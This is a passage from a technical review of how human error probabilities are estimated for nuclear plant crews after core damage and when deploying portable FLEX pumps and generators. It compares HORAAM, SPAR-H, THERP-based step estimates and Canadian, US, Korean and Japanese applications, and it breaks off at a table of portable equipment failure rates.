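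Fauchille and colleagues therefore proposed to rate the teams' availability for the reactor in question. The three states would be the crew alone, the local team available, and the local and national teams both available. For each action, the analyst would choose the state based on how far other jobs at that reactor or its neighbours had progressed. This would build dependence between reactors into the model, and they thought analysts could then use HORAAM in a PSA of a whole site.

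They also listed the loss of mobile phone contact between the control room and the field workers. None of the seven factors clearly covers this, but they did not propose a new one. Kim and colleagues' own method sets the HEP at 1 whenever communication is lost. That is probably too pessimistic for some jobs, since the crews at Fukushima Daiichi completed several without phones.

### What a single accident can test

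Fauchille and colleagues concluded that the accident confirmed both the choice of factors and their ranking. The choice is fairly well supported, because most of the difficulties they listed fit under one of the factors.

The ranking is much harder to test. At Fukushima, time, information, decisions, tasks and environment were nearly all bad at once, so a model with the factors in any order would have predicted failure. Separating their effects would require mixed cases, such as crews with working gauges who face high radiation. If those crews usually failed and crews with broken gauges in a safe building usually succeeded, the environment should rank above information. The finding on environmental conditions already seems hard to reconcile with a confirmed ranking, because HORAAM is supposed to list the factors in order of influence.

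The comparison did not test the probabilities, because Fauchille and colleagues did not calculate an HEP for any action at Fukushima and compare it with the outcome. If they had, many of the paths would presumably have ended at or near 1, and a failure on those paths would not show whether the value of 0.0001 at the other end of the tree is right. A success on a branch set at 1 would be more informative, because it would prove that value wrong. The venting of Unit 1 might be an example, but only if the analyst counts venting that late as a success.

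Fauchille and Roisin report that IRSN checked about ten human failure probabilities from Level 1, Level 2 and fire studies by recalculating them with CREAM. Analysts had originally estimated them with HORAAM and other methods. The results agreed in order of magnitude. This is mildly reassuring, but only some of the cases concerned actions after core damage, and two methods can agree because the analysts bring the same view of the situation to both.

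### HORAAM since 2012

HORAAM was still IRSN's usual method for Level 2 in 2016, according to Fauchille and Roisin, while EDF used its own method, MEPEM. Analysts in other countries had mostly adapted Level 1 methods. Liu, He and colleagues (2016), in *Application of SPAR-H Method in Level 2 PSA-HRA*, mention that analysts in Germany and Spain used THERP and that a Belgian firm combined it with SPAR-H.

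After 2020, IRSN changed its approach to immediate actions. Fritel and colleagues report that it had previously worked from the SAMG's list of actions, and that some earlier estimates, based on engineering judgement or bounding values, were quite pessimistic. Its analysts switched to the detailed control-room procedures and went to several plants with stopwatches. They timed checks, conversations, walks to equipment and the opening and closing of valves, then added up the times for each action.

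For example, the crew must open the relief valves within two hours of core damage, because the equipment is not qualified for use after that. If the attempt from the control room fails and the crew then tries locally, the valves should be open after 53 minutes. If the local attempt also fails, 67 minutes remain. A second local attempt takes 25 minutes, which leaves a margin of 42 minutes.

The filtered vent is preheated and ready 106 minutes after core melt starts if everything works from the control room. After a total loss of power, it is ready at 437 minutes with four field workers, or at 353 minutes with six.

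These times are much better evidence than a choice between "short" and "long", but they come from inspections of intact plants. Fritel and colleagues allow for poor lighting and for areas with radiological controls, but describe no allowance for debris or flooding. If such conditions made the second local attempt take 2.7 times as long, that attempt would use up the whole 67 minutes. The timings also do not cover delayed actions, in which the crisis organisation must deliberate first.

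It is unclear whether IRSN made the changes to HORAAM that it recommended after Fukushima. Fritel and colleagues do not name the method. In 2025 IRSN and the French nuclear regulator merged to form ASNR, which maintains Level 2 PSAs for the 900- and 1,300-megawatt reactors. *KANT, the ASNR Probabilistic Software for Level 2 PSA* (Bayle-Ruault des Courchamps, Rahni and Raimond, 2026) describes the program ASNR uses for these studies. Analysts can build models of human error into KANT alongside models of equipment and physical processes, but the paper does not identify the HRA method that supplies the HEPs.

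## SPAR-H applied to actions after core damage

Idaho National Laboratory developed SPAR-H as a simple tool for the NRC's risk analysts. Its standard guidance does not address Level 2, whereas HORAAM was designed for severe accidents. But US utilities and the NRC already use SPAR-H widely, and analysts in several countries have tried applying it to actions after core damage.

### How the calculation works

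The analyst decides whether a task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis means working out what is happening and what to do about it, and action means carrying out the decision. The nominal HEP, which applies under ordinary conditions, is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst rates eight performance shaping factors, SPAR-H's name for performance-influencing factors. Each rating has a multiplier, and the analyst multiplies the nominal HEP by all eight to get the HEP. If the task involves both diagnosis and action, the analyst adds their HEPs.

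Liu and colleagues reproduce the multipliers from NUREG/CR-6883, the manual the NRC published in 2005. A nominal rating always has a multiplier of 1.

| Factor | Ratings that raise the HEP | Ratings that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate (10) | Extra (0.1), expansive (0.01) |
| Stress | High (2), extreme (5) | None |
| Complexity | Moderate (2), high (5) | Obvious diagnosis (0.1) |
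| Experience and training | Low (10 for diagnosis, 3 for action) | High (0.5) |
| Procedures | Poor (5), incomplete (20), not available (50) | Symptom-oriented (0.5, diagnosis only) |
| Ergonomics, including instruments | Poor (10), missing or misleading (50) | Good (0.5) |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded (5) | None |
| Work processes | Poor (2 for diagnosis, 5 for action) | Good (0.8 for diagnosis, 0.5 for action) |

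Two ratings bypass the multiplication. If there is not enough time, or the crew is unfit for duty, the HEP is 1.

SPAR-H is easier than THERP to apply to a new situation, because the analyst rates general conditions instead of looking for a similar task in a table. But most of the multipliers behind those ratings come from THERP, according to St. Germain and colleagues, and so date from 1983.

Multiplication can also give impossible results. Suppose an emergency team has to diagnose the state of a damaged reactor under extreme stress (5), with high complexity (5) and poor procedures (5). The product is 125, and 0.01 × 125 is 1.25, which cannot be a probability. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H analysts therefore use a correction:

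HEP = N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

N is the nominal HEP, here 0.01, and M is the product of the multipliers, here 125. The HEP is therefore 0.01 × 125 / (0.01 × 124 + 1), or about 0.56.

The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of failure instead of the probability. An HEP of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 125 gives odds of 125 to 99, or a probability of 0.56. The probability stays below 1 however large the multiplier is.

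### When every condition is bad

The correction prevents error probabilities above 1, but it also gives all the worst situations probabilities close to 1. The table shows how the probability in the diagnosis example changes as conditions get worse, with extreme stress and high complexity in every row.

| Other conditions | Product of multipliers | HEP |
|---|---|---|
| Poor procedures | 125 | 0.56 |
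| Misleading instruments, nominal procedures | 1,250 | 0.93 |
| Misleading instruments and poor procedures | 6,250 | 0.98 |
| Misleading instruments, poor procedures and low training | 62,500 | 0.998 |

In the second row, the multiplier of 50 for misleading instruments replaces the multiplier of 5 for poor procedures, so the product is 5 × 5 × 50. Between the second row and the last, the product grows fiftyfold, but the HEP rises by less than 8%.

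Under otherwise ordinary conditions, poor procedures raise the HEP for diagnosis from 0.01 to 0.05. When stress is extreme, complexity is high and the instruments are misleading, poor procedures raise it only from 0.93 to 0.98. A plant that rewrote its guidelines for such a situation would therefore barely reduce its calculated risk. This may be correct, since a team that believes a false water level could fail however good its guideline is. But the result comes from the arithmetic, and nobody has observed enough teams in these conditions to check it.

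There is some evidence for the multiplier of 50. Raganelli and Kirwan describe an international benchmark, led by the NRC, that compared HRA methods' predictions with crews' performance in a simulator. One scenario included misleading instruments, which affected the crews significantly, and the benchmark found the multiplier's size appropriate. The crews were licensed operators using EOPs, so the benchmark supports using the multiplier alone before core damage, but offers much less support for multiplying it by several others in a severe accident.

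SPAR-H also assumes that performance worsens steadily as conditions do. Raganelli and Kirwan consider whether crews might instead cope with increasing difficulty up to some point and then break down, much as an aircraft flies predictably within certain limits of speed and angle but stalls outside them. They note that the crews at Fukushima did not "stall", but one accident is not enough to say whether such a limit exists or where it might be.

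### What the factors should mean after core damage

In 2014 Idaho National Laboratory and the regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, began a joint project to reassess the human actions credited in a Canadian plant's PSA. In *Assessment of Human Interactions Credited in Canadian PSA Using SPAR-H Method*, Chatri, Banaseanu and colleagues explain that there was no strong consensus on the best HRA method.

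Boring and colleagues, writing for the project in 2015, looked at methods that others had tried for Level 2. At the Swiss plant Beznau, for example, an analyst had used THERP and a related method to produce a single table of HEPs based on task difficulty, and acknowledged that the table was much less accurate than the plant's Level 1 models. Boring and colleagues regard the table as a rough screening tool. They point out that HORAAM does not directly treat SAMGs. They recommend that utilities adapt a method they already know and use HORAAM's factors to make that method's definitions more precise.

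Some of SPAR-H's ratings make little sense without Level 1 conditions such as working instruments and detailed procedures. In 2016 St. Germain and colleagues proposed a version for Level 2 that removes those ratings and leaves the multipliers unchanged. They presented it as an initial concept and wanted other experts' opinions on it.

They removed the nominal rating for stress, so an analyst has to choose at least "high". Floods, earthquakes and other events that physically threaten staff may justify "extreme". Even that rating may not account for every source of stress. According to Raganelli and Kirwan, most HRA methods base their stress factor on workload and time pressure, and have not always considered the burden of coping with deaths or making an irreversible decision.

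Analysts can no longer rate complexity as "obvious diagnosis", because a crew would probably have acted on an obvious diagnosis before the core was damaged. St. Germain and colleagues recommend at least moderate complexity once the emergency organisation is active or the plant has entered its SAMGs, and suggest high complexity if the team depends on remote readings for key information. The best rating for procedures in a SAMG action is nominal. If the guideline offers many options with little help in choosing, the analyst should rate procedures as poor.

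No plant can claim a high level of experience and training for actions after core damage. For portable equipment, analysts should rate experience and training as low until the plant can document that everyone expected to use the equipment has practised moving and installing it. Analysts can no longer rate ergonomics or work processes as good, and they should rate ergonomics as poor if a flood, heavy snow or an earthquake is likely to disrupt transport or installation of the equipment.

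The remaining two factors, available time and fitness for duty, keep all their ratings, but the analyst has more to consider. For available time, the analyst has to allow for slower communication with the technical support center and for gathering people and equipment. For fitness for duty, the analyst should ask how tired the crew will be and whether replacements can reach the site.

St. Germain and colleagues expect these changes to make results slightly more conservative, but for some actions the increase is considerable. With nominal time, the original ratings allow a diagnosis HEP as low as 0.0001. Under the new guidance, high stress and moderate complexity alone give a SAMG action an HEP of 0.01 × 2 × 2, or 0.04.

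### Three Canadian actions

St. Germain and colleagues also recalculated three HEPs that the Canadian utility had obtained with its own Level 2 method. That method rates the difficulty of diagnosis and execution for each action, assigns each rating a value of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, and adds the two values.

| Action | Utility's HEP | SPAR-H HEP | Ratings that were not nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start low-pressure emergency cooling, with emergency power already running | 0.002 | 0.004 | Extra time, high stress |
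| Restart the shutdown cooling system | 0.011 | 0.024 | High stress, moderate complexity, symptom-oriented procedures |
| Start recirculating the dousing water after two failed actions | 0.2 | 0.11 | High stress, high complexity |

The results differ by about a factor of two. St. Germain and colleagues conclude that SPAR-H is suitable for Level 2 and that its factors tend to make results more repeatable. As with IRSN's CREAM recalculations, though, the agreement may only mean that the analysts judged the actions similarly. Testing repeatability would require several analysts to rate the same action independently.

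The first calculation does not follow the new guidance. The action comes from a severe accident guideline, so its complexity should be rated at least moderate. Rating it moderate doubles the HEP to 0.008.

The third leaves out dependence. Multiplying the ratings gives exactly 0.11, which includes no increase for the two earlier failures. If the crew caused those failures, SPAR-H's formula for moderate dependence, (1 + 6 × HEP) / 7, would raise the result to about 0.24, which happens to be closer to the utility's figure.

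### The Chinese calculation

Chinese analysts had applied SPAR-H to Level 2 before the Canadian project. Boring and colleagues summarise a 2013 study by Y. Wang, who matched the special features of severe accidents to SPAR-H's eight factors. Extra emergency teams, for example, affect available time, complexity and work processes. Wang also set the HEP to 1 if nobody can reach the work location or obtain a required tool.

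Liu and colleagues give a full calculation for a SAMG action in which the control-room crew must open relief valves to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit after the core has overheated. The crew has 30 minutes from when the core exit temperature passes 650°C. Entering the SAMGs, including getting approval from the chief emergency director, takes two minutes, deciding to open the valves takes five, and opening them takes two.

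For diagnosis, they rated stress as extreme and everything else as nominal, which gives 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. For action, they rated stress as extreme (5), the procedures as poor (5) because the SAMGs lack detailed steps, and the time as extra (0.1) because the crew still has 23 minutes for a two-minute job. This gives 0.001 × 5 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.0025. The total HEP is 0.0525, or roughly one failure in 19 attempts.

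Nearly all of this comes from one rating, the stress during diagnosis. The nominal ratings matter just as much, and some are generous. Liu and colleagues assumed everyone was well trained, although they write elsewhere in the paper that experience of severe accidents is normally scarce. Under St. Germain and colleagues' guidance, complexity would be rated at least moderate, which raises the total to about 0.10. If training is also rated low, the total is about 0.52. So two analysts could defend HEPs that differ by a factor of ten for the same valves, crew and half-hour.

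### Whether a loosely defined action can have an HEP

These calculations assume that the analyst knows what the crew is supposed to do. The NRC tells its analysts that SPAR-H is only for quantifying human failures and does not explain how to identify them or include them in a model. An EOP usually specifies the task, but a SAMG often does not.

Raganelli and Kirwan explain that Level 2 models usually contain very general actions, such as starting high-pressure feed, without breaking them down into tasks. The models also group accidents that leave the plant in a similar state, so one HEP may have to cover both a crew with lights and working valves and a crew without either. It is therefore unclear which tasks and conditions an analyst is rating when assigning a single level of complexity to such an action.

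In reply, they propose working at a more useful level of detail. Experts would write several "bounding scenarios" describing how an accident might unfold and what the crew would see and have available at each point. Analysts could then break the work in each scenario into tasks and apply an HRA method to them.

An older British project, DORRET, suggests what such a breakdown might include. Its researchers studied 78 incidents, selected from more than 5,400, to understand how operators recover from situations that deteriorate over many hours. They described recovery in six stages: recognising the need to act, identifying the options, understanding how complex those options are, deciding, having an organisation capable of carrying out the decision, and checking whether it worked. For venting, an analyst could ask at each stage what would prevent the operators from going further.

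Defining scenarios in more detail helps, but the analyst also has to estimate how likely each one is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the HEP for venting is 0.05 with power and 0.9 without it. The overall HEP is 0.135 if power is available in nine accidents out of ten, but 0.475 if it is available in only half of them. The added detail is still an improvement, because the PRA's equipment models can supply the probability of losing power, and engineers know more about batteries and switchboards than about emergency teams.

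A team may understand the situation correctly and still decide to wait, as TEPCO did before venting Unit 1. SPAR-H's nominal HEP of 0.01 covers only mistakes in diagnosis, so the analyst needs a separate estimate of how often a competent team would choose to wait.

Raganelli and Kirwan tentatively conclude that analysts can "have a go" at quantification with existing methods, but that the results are largely educated guesses. That seems fair for most SAMG actions. Opening relief valves from the control room within half an hour is defined well enough for an HEP to be meaningful, even if uncertain, but an entry such as "operators mitigate the release" is too vague.

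### Giving no credit

An analyst who distrusts these numbers can give the action no credit, which means setting its HEP to 1. Analysts using SPAR-H were still doing this for portable equipment in 2018. Unlike Wang, they applied that value to a whole class of actions without first establishing that a particular place or tool could not be reached.

Using the Level 2 guidance, an analyst might rate the physical work of connecting a portable generator in a flood as having extreme stress (5), moderate complexity (2), low training (3) and poor ergonomics (10). With nominal time and procedures, the HEP is about 0.23. If time is barely adequate, it is about 0.75. St. Germain and colleagues warn against penalising the same difficulty under several factors, and here the flood affects both stress and ergonomics. Rating stress as high instead of extreme lowers the HEP from 0.23 to about 0.11. All these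 estimates are uncertain, but none is close to 1.

Giving no credit is cautious if the only decision is whether a plant meets a risk limit. A plant that passes in a model where the crew always fails would also pass with a realistic HEP. This holds only if doing nothing is the worst the crew can do. After core damage, the crew might vent a containment that would have held, releasing radioactive gas. A model in which the crew never vents omits that release.

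Giving no credit for an action becomes misleading when someone uses the model to compare options. Suppose the true HEP for connecting the generator is 0.4, and the plant can either build a barrier that prevents a quarter of the floods or pay for training that reduces the HEP to 0.1. The barrier would cut the risk from this cause by 25% and the training by 75%. In a model that gives no credit, the barrier still cuts the risk by 25%, but the training appears to make no difference.

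The same problem affects inspections, where an assumption that overstates the plant's total risk can understate the importance of a particular fault. Suppose that a severe flood occurs once in 10,000 years and the true HEP is 0.1, so the core melts from this cause once in 100,000 years. If inspectors find that the generator has been broken all year, the flood risk for that year was ten times as high. A model that gives no credit for using the generator shows no increase, because it already assumes that the core melts in every severe flood.

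International guidance on Level 2 assessment also favours realistic estimates. *Development and Application of Level 2 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023), which the International Atomic Energy Agency sent to its member states for comment, is a draft revision of a 2010 guide. It describes PSA as a systematic and realistic way to determine the frequencies and consequences of accidents. It also repeats an existing requirement to use PSA to establish that no design feature makes a disproportionately large or significantly uncertain contribution to risk. An HEP of 1 can make a type of accident look disproportionately important only because the analyst declined to estimate what the crew would do.

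The draft covers human and equipment reliability and the sources of uncertainty in both, and returns to the subject for sites with several reactors. It lists comparing design options and developing SAMGs among the uses of Level 2 studies. An analyst who has set the HEP for a SAMG action at 1 cannot use the study to test whether a better guideline would reduce the risk.

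## Error rates from routine tasks applied to portable pumps and generators

Many analysts working on FLEX have divided an action into small steps that resemble ordinary plant work and looked up an error rate for each one, instead of rating the action's general conditions as SPAR-H analysts do. To use a portable generator, for example, somebody has to decide that it is needed, and a crew has to fetch the tools, tow the generator to the right place, connect its cables and start it. Steps such as connecting cables and closing circuit breakers are everyday work, although the whole job is not.

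### Two sources of error rates

Analysts usually use THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, for the physical steps. A. D. Swain and H. E. Guttmann of Sandia National Laboratories published its handbook in 1983. The analyst finds the table entry closest to the step and multiplies its HEP by a factor for stress and by a recovery factor, which is the probability that nobody notices the error and corrects it.

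Recovery factors have to allow for dependence, because a person checking a colleague's work tends to share the colleague's assumptions. For low dependence, THERP's formula is (1 + 19p) / 20, where p is the checker's own HEP. The checker misses about 7% of the errors if p is 0.021, and 5% even if p is zero.

For decisions, analysts often use cause-based decision trees, which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research organisation, published in 1992. Each tree covers one cause of failure, such as missing or misread data. The analyst answers a few questions, such as whether the operator has to leave the main control area to see a reading, and the answers determine the HEP.

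Working in steps lets a reviewer see which task each number belongs to and dispute it separately. However, the numbers are old, and many methods share them. The NRC notes that, with a few exceptions, the HRA methods it has used take their HEPs directly or generally from THERP. If two of these methods agree on a FLEX action, the agreement may only reflect their common source.

### US guidance and the value of 0.1

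US guidance on FLEX began with EPRI's *Incorporating Flexible Mitigation Strategies into PRA Models* (2014), which reported a survey of plants and a detailed review of several FLEX strategies and procedures. The project team divided the strategies into generic subtasks and compared these subtasks with what existing HRA methods could quantify. They identified HRA and equipment data as the areas that needed more research before analysts could properly include FLEX in a PRA.

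*Simplified Human Reliability Analysis Process for Emergency Mitigation Equipment (EME) Deployment* (MacLeod, Parry and colleagues, 2014) describes a simpler method that Ontario Power Generation and Bruce Power had already applied in PRAs of their Canadian plants. The method covers fetching, transporting and installing the equipment, while existing methods cover the decision to use it and its later operation. The analyst starts from an HEP of 0.1 for the whole deployment and adjusts it for the hazard, instead of adding up steps.

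The value of 0.1 applies only if the crew has training and good procedures, and at least one member has practised the job. The analyst must also establish that the crew can finish in time, reach the equipment and communicate. If several reactors need equipment, the analyst assumes that the reactor under study receives it last. This cautious assumption accounts for the competition for equipment seen at Fukushima Daiichi.

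For high winds, the analyst doubles the time for each part of the job that debris might obstruct. Suppose a crew has 150 minutes to set up a generator, and normally needs 40 to tow it and 50 to install it. Debris on the route and at the connection point raises the estimate from 90 minutes to 180, so the analyst gives the action no credit. If there is still enough time but the crew has to work while the wind is blowing, the analyst multiplies the HEP by 2, a stress factor from THERP.

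MacLeod and colleagues advise against crediting an action if part of it must be done in a flooded area, unless the analyst can show that the water would make little difference. An analyst who followed this advice would probably not credit towing a generator through one to three feet of water.

The 0.1 has little support. MacLeod and colleagues say it is consistent with a screening value in NUREG-1792, an NRC guidance document. Analysts use deliberately high screening values to identify which actions deserve closer study, so the NUREG-1792 value does not measure how often crews fail to deploy pumps.

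In a 2015 white paper, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, proposed a streamlined way to credit FLEX. The method used the same base HEP of 0.1 and doubled it in adverse conditions, and some passages of the white paper match the Canadian paper almost word for word. NRC licensing staff wrote in *NRR\DRA PRA Licensing Branch Comments on Industry White Papers for Crediting FLEX* (2015) that the 0.1 was "not supported by any analyses or data".

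They thought the approach might still serve limited purposes, such as judging the seriousness of an inspection finding or deciding whether a plant may briefly depart from a licence condition. A single HEP might be enough in these cases if it was arguably conservative and the NRC's HRA specialists accepted it. Analysts may also know what the weather was, or be able to forecast it for a few days.

For a permanent change to a plant's licence, the staff expected a full HRA that met the industry's PRA standard and accounted for each operator action and the dependence between actions. They also expected adding FLEX to count as an upgrade of the PRA model, which would require a peer review.

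The staff's most important technical objection was to NEI's treatment of weather. NEI argued that the 0.1 figure was already an average over heat, cold, rain, snow and darkness, because these conditions occur independently of when a crew needs the equipment. The staff replied that this might be valid for accidents that start inside the plant, but not when the same storm cuts the power and blocks the road. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews fail 5% of the time in ordinary weather and 50% of the time in severe storms, which occupy 2% of the year. The average HEP is about 0.06, but the HEP for a power loss caused by a severe storm is 0.5.

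The staff also noted that the white paper's times for transporting, installing and operating the equipment came from validation studies, which did not reflect conditions after an external event. Doubling the HEP might not correct for this, since adverse conditions could slow the crew enough to make the job infeasible. The staff also questioned the use of a go/no-go judgement of whether command and control was working, because PRAs usually assign a range of values to elements such as the quality of procedures and cues.

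The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2016) lists a March 2016 workshop on these comments. NEI published fuller guidance, NEI 16-06, the same year. According to Park, Ulrich and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling FLEX Human Actions Using the EMRALD Dynamic Risk Assessment Tool*, this guidance bases the analysis of FLEX actions on THERP and the cause-based trees. That gives a reviewer more to examine than a single value of 0.1, but it only partly answers the objection about missing data because both methods predate FLEX by about twenty years or more.

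EPRI researcher Presley (2017), in *Modeling of Portable Mitigation Equipment in PRA*, told a public meeting that modelling portable equipment was in many cases similar to modelling installed equipment, but that HRA methods might not directly apply to every action. EPRI was then researching this issue and equipment failure rates.

In June 2020 the NRC still counted both subjects among its remaining challenges, although Franovich (2020), in *Enhancing Safety with the Expanded Use of FLEX*, described the work as 90% complete. The HRA part of that work centred on the NRC's new method. A utility seeking FLEX credit for a licence change therefore had good reason to defend each HEP for its own plant and hazards rather than rely on the industry's general approach.

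### A Korean calculation

Kim, Jung and Park (2018) give an example of a step-by-step estimate in *Human Reliability Analysis of the FLEX/MACST Actions deploying Portable Equipment*. South Korea had introduced probabilistic safety goals in 2015, so plants needed to include their new portable equipment in the PSA. The researchers wanted only a rough estimate, so they used a method that EPRI had published in 2016 for external events, mainly earthquakes, even though it had no specific guidance for portable equipment.

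They considered three arrangements: a generator already in place, one deployed by the on-site emergency team, and one deployed by a team called in from outside. They calculated an HEP for the second. The table shows their steps, with errors in the same step combined.

| Step | Calculation | HEP |
|---|---|---|
| Order the team to start | 0.006 × 0.05 | 0.00030 |
| Prepare tools and components | 0.0042 × 5 × 0.07 | 0.00147 |
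| Select and load the generator | 0.0013 × 5 × 0.32 | 0.00208 |
| Transport and unload it | No number given | Not included |
| Connect the cables | 0.021 × 5 × 0.013 | 0.00137 |
| Start the generator and close the breaker | 0.01555 × 5 × 0.013 | 0.00101 |
| Total | | 0.00623 |

The first number in each calculation is the basic HEP, the 5 is the factor for high stress, and the last number is the recovery factor. The calculation for the order to start has no stress factor. Its basic HEP comes from a cause-based tree, and the 0.05 is the chance that the technical support center does not correct the shift supervisor's mistake.

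In the cable step, the crew might forget to make a connection (0.0042), leave one loose (0.013) or connect the generator to the wrong electrical bus (0.0038). These probabilities add up to 0.021. Adjusting for stress raises the sum to 0.105, and applying the recovery factor lowers it to about 0.0014.

The total of 0.00623 means about one failure in 160 attempts. It does not include transport. Kim and colleagues list damage to the generator and debris on the road as possible transport problems, but they give only a symbol for the probability of failure. If transport fails one time in ten, the overall HEP is about 0.11, and the other steps add little to it. For loading and connecting the generator, they used surrogate values until better ones became available.

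The checks affect the estimate even more than the missing transport figure suggests. If every recovery factor is set to 1, meaning nobody catches any mistake, the HEP is about 0.2, more than thirty times the published total. The estimate therefore depends more on how often somebody notices mistakes with cables than on how often people make them.

Kim and colleagues give an HEP of 0.013 for forgetting to tell the control room that the connection is complete, but they leave this error out of the sum. They also use 0.013 as the recovery factor for the connection and start-up steps, though it is not entirely clear who would notice a mistake in those steps. They may have meant that the report prompts the control room to check the work, so that forgetting it matters only if there is already a mistake. If the control room cannot proceed without the report, the omission belongs in the sum and the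 total rises to about 0.019.

Either way, the check probably needs a working radio or telephone. If a flood disabled communications and nobody else checked the connection and start-up, the HEP would be about 0.17. The researchers list communication as a performance-influencing factor, but the calculation has no separate case for losing it.

The Korean estimate also leaves out the chance that a crew does everything correctly but finishes too late. Kim and colleagues drew a timeline for each arrangement, but their HEP covers only mistakes. They excluded refuelling as well.

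For the steps after the order to start, the Korean total is about 0.006, while the Canadian method would begin at 0.1. Some of this difference might come from transport, which only the Canadian figure includes, but transport would have to fail more than 9% of the time to account for all of it. To adjust for stress, the Canadian method multiplies by 2 only if the crew has to work during the storm, whereas the Korean calculation multiplies nearly every step by 5.

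### Japanese rules for outdoor work

THERP has no entry for a portable pump or a fire hose. Its entries for equipment operated outside the control room cover circuit breakers, cable connectors, manual valves and a few other items. Nonose, Kirimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Models and Knowhow for Human Reliability Analysis on Portable Equipment*, set out rules for choosing the nearest entry, so that analysts do not each invent their own. The researchers work at CRIEPI, the Japanese power industry's research institute, and had applied an earlier version of the rules in a tsunami PRA.

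The rules divide a job into essential steps, recovery steps and steps that do not affect success. Analysts give an essential step an HEP of zero if failure is hard to imagine, if long practice has made the step automatic, or if success is immediately obvious and the crew cannot continue without it. They still count the time the step takes.

Setting some HEPs to zero prevents trivial steps from dominating the error estimate for a long procedure, but it can hide a problem with the equipment. For example, attaching a hose seems to qualify for an HEP of zero because a worker would notice at once if the coupling did not fit, but the worker would still need the right coupling to complete the step.

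Checks can also lead to HEPs of zero. Nonose and colleagues assume that nobody would fail to notice a portable machine vibrating as it starts, so they apply a THERP entry for noticing a change in a status lamp, which has an HEP of zero. That seems reasonable for somebody standing next to the machine, but a generator connected to the wrong bus also vibrates. The rules allow a final check of whether the whole job has worked, such as whether water is entering the reactor, and this is better evidence of success.

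Crediting too many checks can produce implausibly low numbers. If a step has an HEP of 0.01 and three people check it, each missing one error in twenty, the result is 0.00000125. The Japanese rules normally allow credit for no more than two checks. Analysts can also set a minimum HEP of 0.00001 if people check only their own work, or 0.000001 if somebody else checks it. Nonose and colleagues take these limits from the THERP handbook, but nobody has observed enough outdoor work in a tsunami to know whether either value is achievable.

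The cause-based trees also need adapting, because an emergency operations facility, not the control room, would decide to send out portable equipment. Nonose and colleagues replace the control room with the facility in the trees' questions. If the facility's screens show the necessary plant data, for example, the analyst answers that the data are available. The approach assumes that the team has enough time to understand the situation and decide.

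They also adjust the checks. Teams within the facility count as reviewing their own work, while the control-room crew can count as an additional group with its own information. But after core damage, the control room may be waiting for the facility's decision and unable to correct it, so the analyst has to judge whether that check is still realistic. At Fukushima Daiichi, the computer system that shared plant data had lost power, which would also change the answer to the question about data.

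The error probability for refuelling is difficult to estimate because a crew may have to refuel many times. Nonose and colleagues point out that adding up the human error probabilities (HEPs) can give a result above 1. This is partly an arithmetic problem. With an HEP of 0.01 and 120 refuellings, the sum is 1.2, but the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 0.70, if attempts are independent. Nonose and colleagues argue that letting the error probability accumulate this way is also unrealistic because people improve with practice, so they adjust the dependence between successive attempts to represent that improvement.

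The fire engine at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 2 ran out of fuel because radiation kept workers from staying beside it. Practice would not have helped with that, though it probably does make people better at handling a fuel can. Crews also tire over several days, so an analyst needs a reason to think that learning outweighs fatigue.

### Whether a step keeps its error rate

All step-by-step estimates assume that the error rate for a familiar step still applies, after adjustment, when the step is part of an emergency job. This is most plausible when the emergency work is nearly the same as the routine work. Closing a labelled breaker in a dry, lit building may differ little from routine work except for the stress, but connecting a cable outdoors in the dark, in wet gloves while standing in water, is almost a different task.

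A single multiplier for stress cannot capture well how conditions affect some errors more than others. In the Korean calculation, the factor of 5 applies equally to forgetting a tool, choosing the wrong generator and leaving a cable loose. Darkness would make labels much harder to read but might have little effect on whether a worker remembers a tool. Cold would probably affect the cable connection most. An analyst could set a different factor for each step, but would need evidence for each factor.

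Park and colleagues also doubt how well older HRA methods suit FLEX. They point out that FLEX actions take a long time, have uncertain timelines and are sensitive to conditions such as debris, while HRA methods mostly address control-room panels and fixed equipment. They think modifying those methods may be of limited value.

Recovery factors may also change with the setting. In routine work, a second person can check a connection and a supervisor can check it again later. In a flood, the same darkness that causes a mistake can keep the checker from seeing it. The formula for low dependence accounts for colleagues who share assumptions, but analysts have no measurements showing that it also accounts for the effect of poor visibility on both workers.

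Some failures are not caused by an error in any step of the task. The workers who connected the generator truck to Unit 2 at Fukushima Daiichi may have made no errors, but the explosion at Unit 1 damaged their cable. They also had to use an electrical panel that the flood had not damaged. An analyst who lists "connect cables to bus" as a step assumes that a usable bus exists.

Missing parts can easily add more to the HEP than the errors on the list. If, again with invented numbers, an essential connector is missing in one flood out of twenty and the crew cannot improvise a replacement, the HEP is at least 0.05, eight times the Korean total. Crews can sometimes improvise, as they did at Fukushima Daiichi, so not every missing part means failure. But THERP gives error rates for tasks defined in advance, so it has none for a task the crew devises during the accident.

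Coordination between steps is another gap. One team might clear the road while another waits with the generator at the wrong gate, even though both followed their instructions. Kim and colleagues list failure to coordinate with the control room as a possible error but do not give it an HEP. The Japanese method at least treats sending and receiving orders as separate subtasks, which should make such failures easier to find.

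The decomposition can still help a plant find a single unlabelled connector or unchecked decision that accounts for much of the risk, and the plant can fix it without knowing the exact HEP. The total HEP is less reliable than the list of possible errors, because every error the analyst leaves out lowers the total.

### What happened when owners counted equipment failures

Analysts also had few failure rates for portable pumps and generators, though they had them for those permanently installed in plants. NEI's *Optimizing FLEX Equipment Preventive Maintenance Strategies* explains that the industry had little operating history with the portable equipment, so it based its first maintenance plans partly on information from vendors and outside emergency organisations. Plants then had to pool their experience of testing and using the equipment.

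The owners' groups, which represent utilities with each type of reactor, collected these data. Linthicum and Powell's *FLEX Equipment Reliability Data* reports 794 events at 99 plants between the introduction of FLEX and roughly 2019. Analysts read a description of each event and decided whether it was a failure and, if so, whether the machine had failed to start or had stopped after reaching a steady state. Some plants did not provide running hours, so the analysts estimated them from maintenance schedules.

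Idaho National Laboratory reviewed a draft of the work for the NRC. *Evaluation of Weakly Informed Priors for FLEX Data* (Gentillon, Atwood and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the draft's counts. The table compares failures to start in the three largest groups with the average rates for similar installed equipment.

| Portable equipment | Failures / starts | Portable rate | Installed rate | Ratio |
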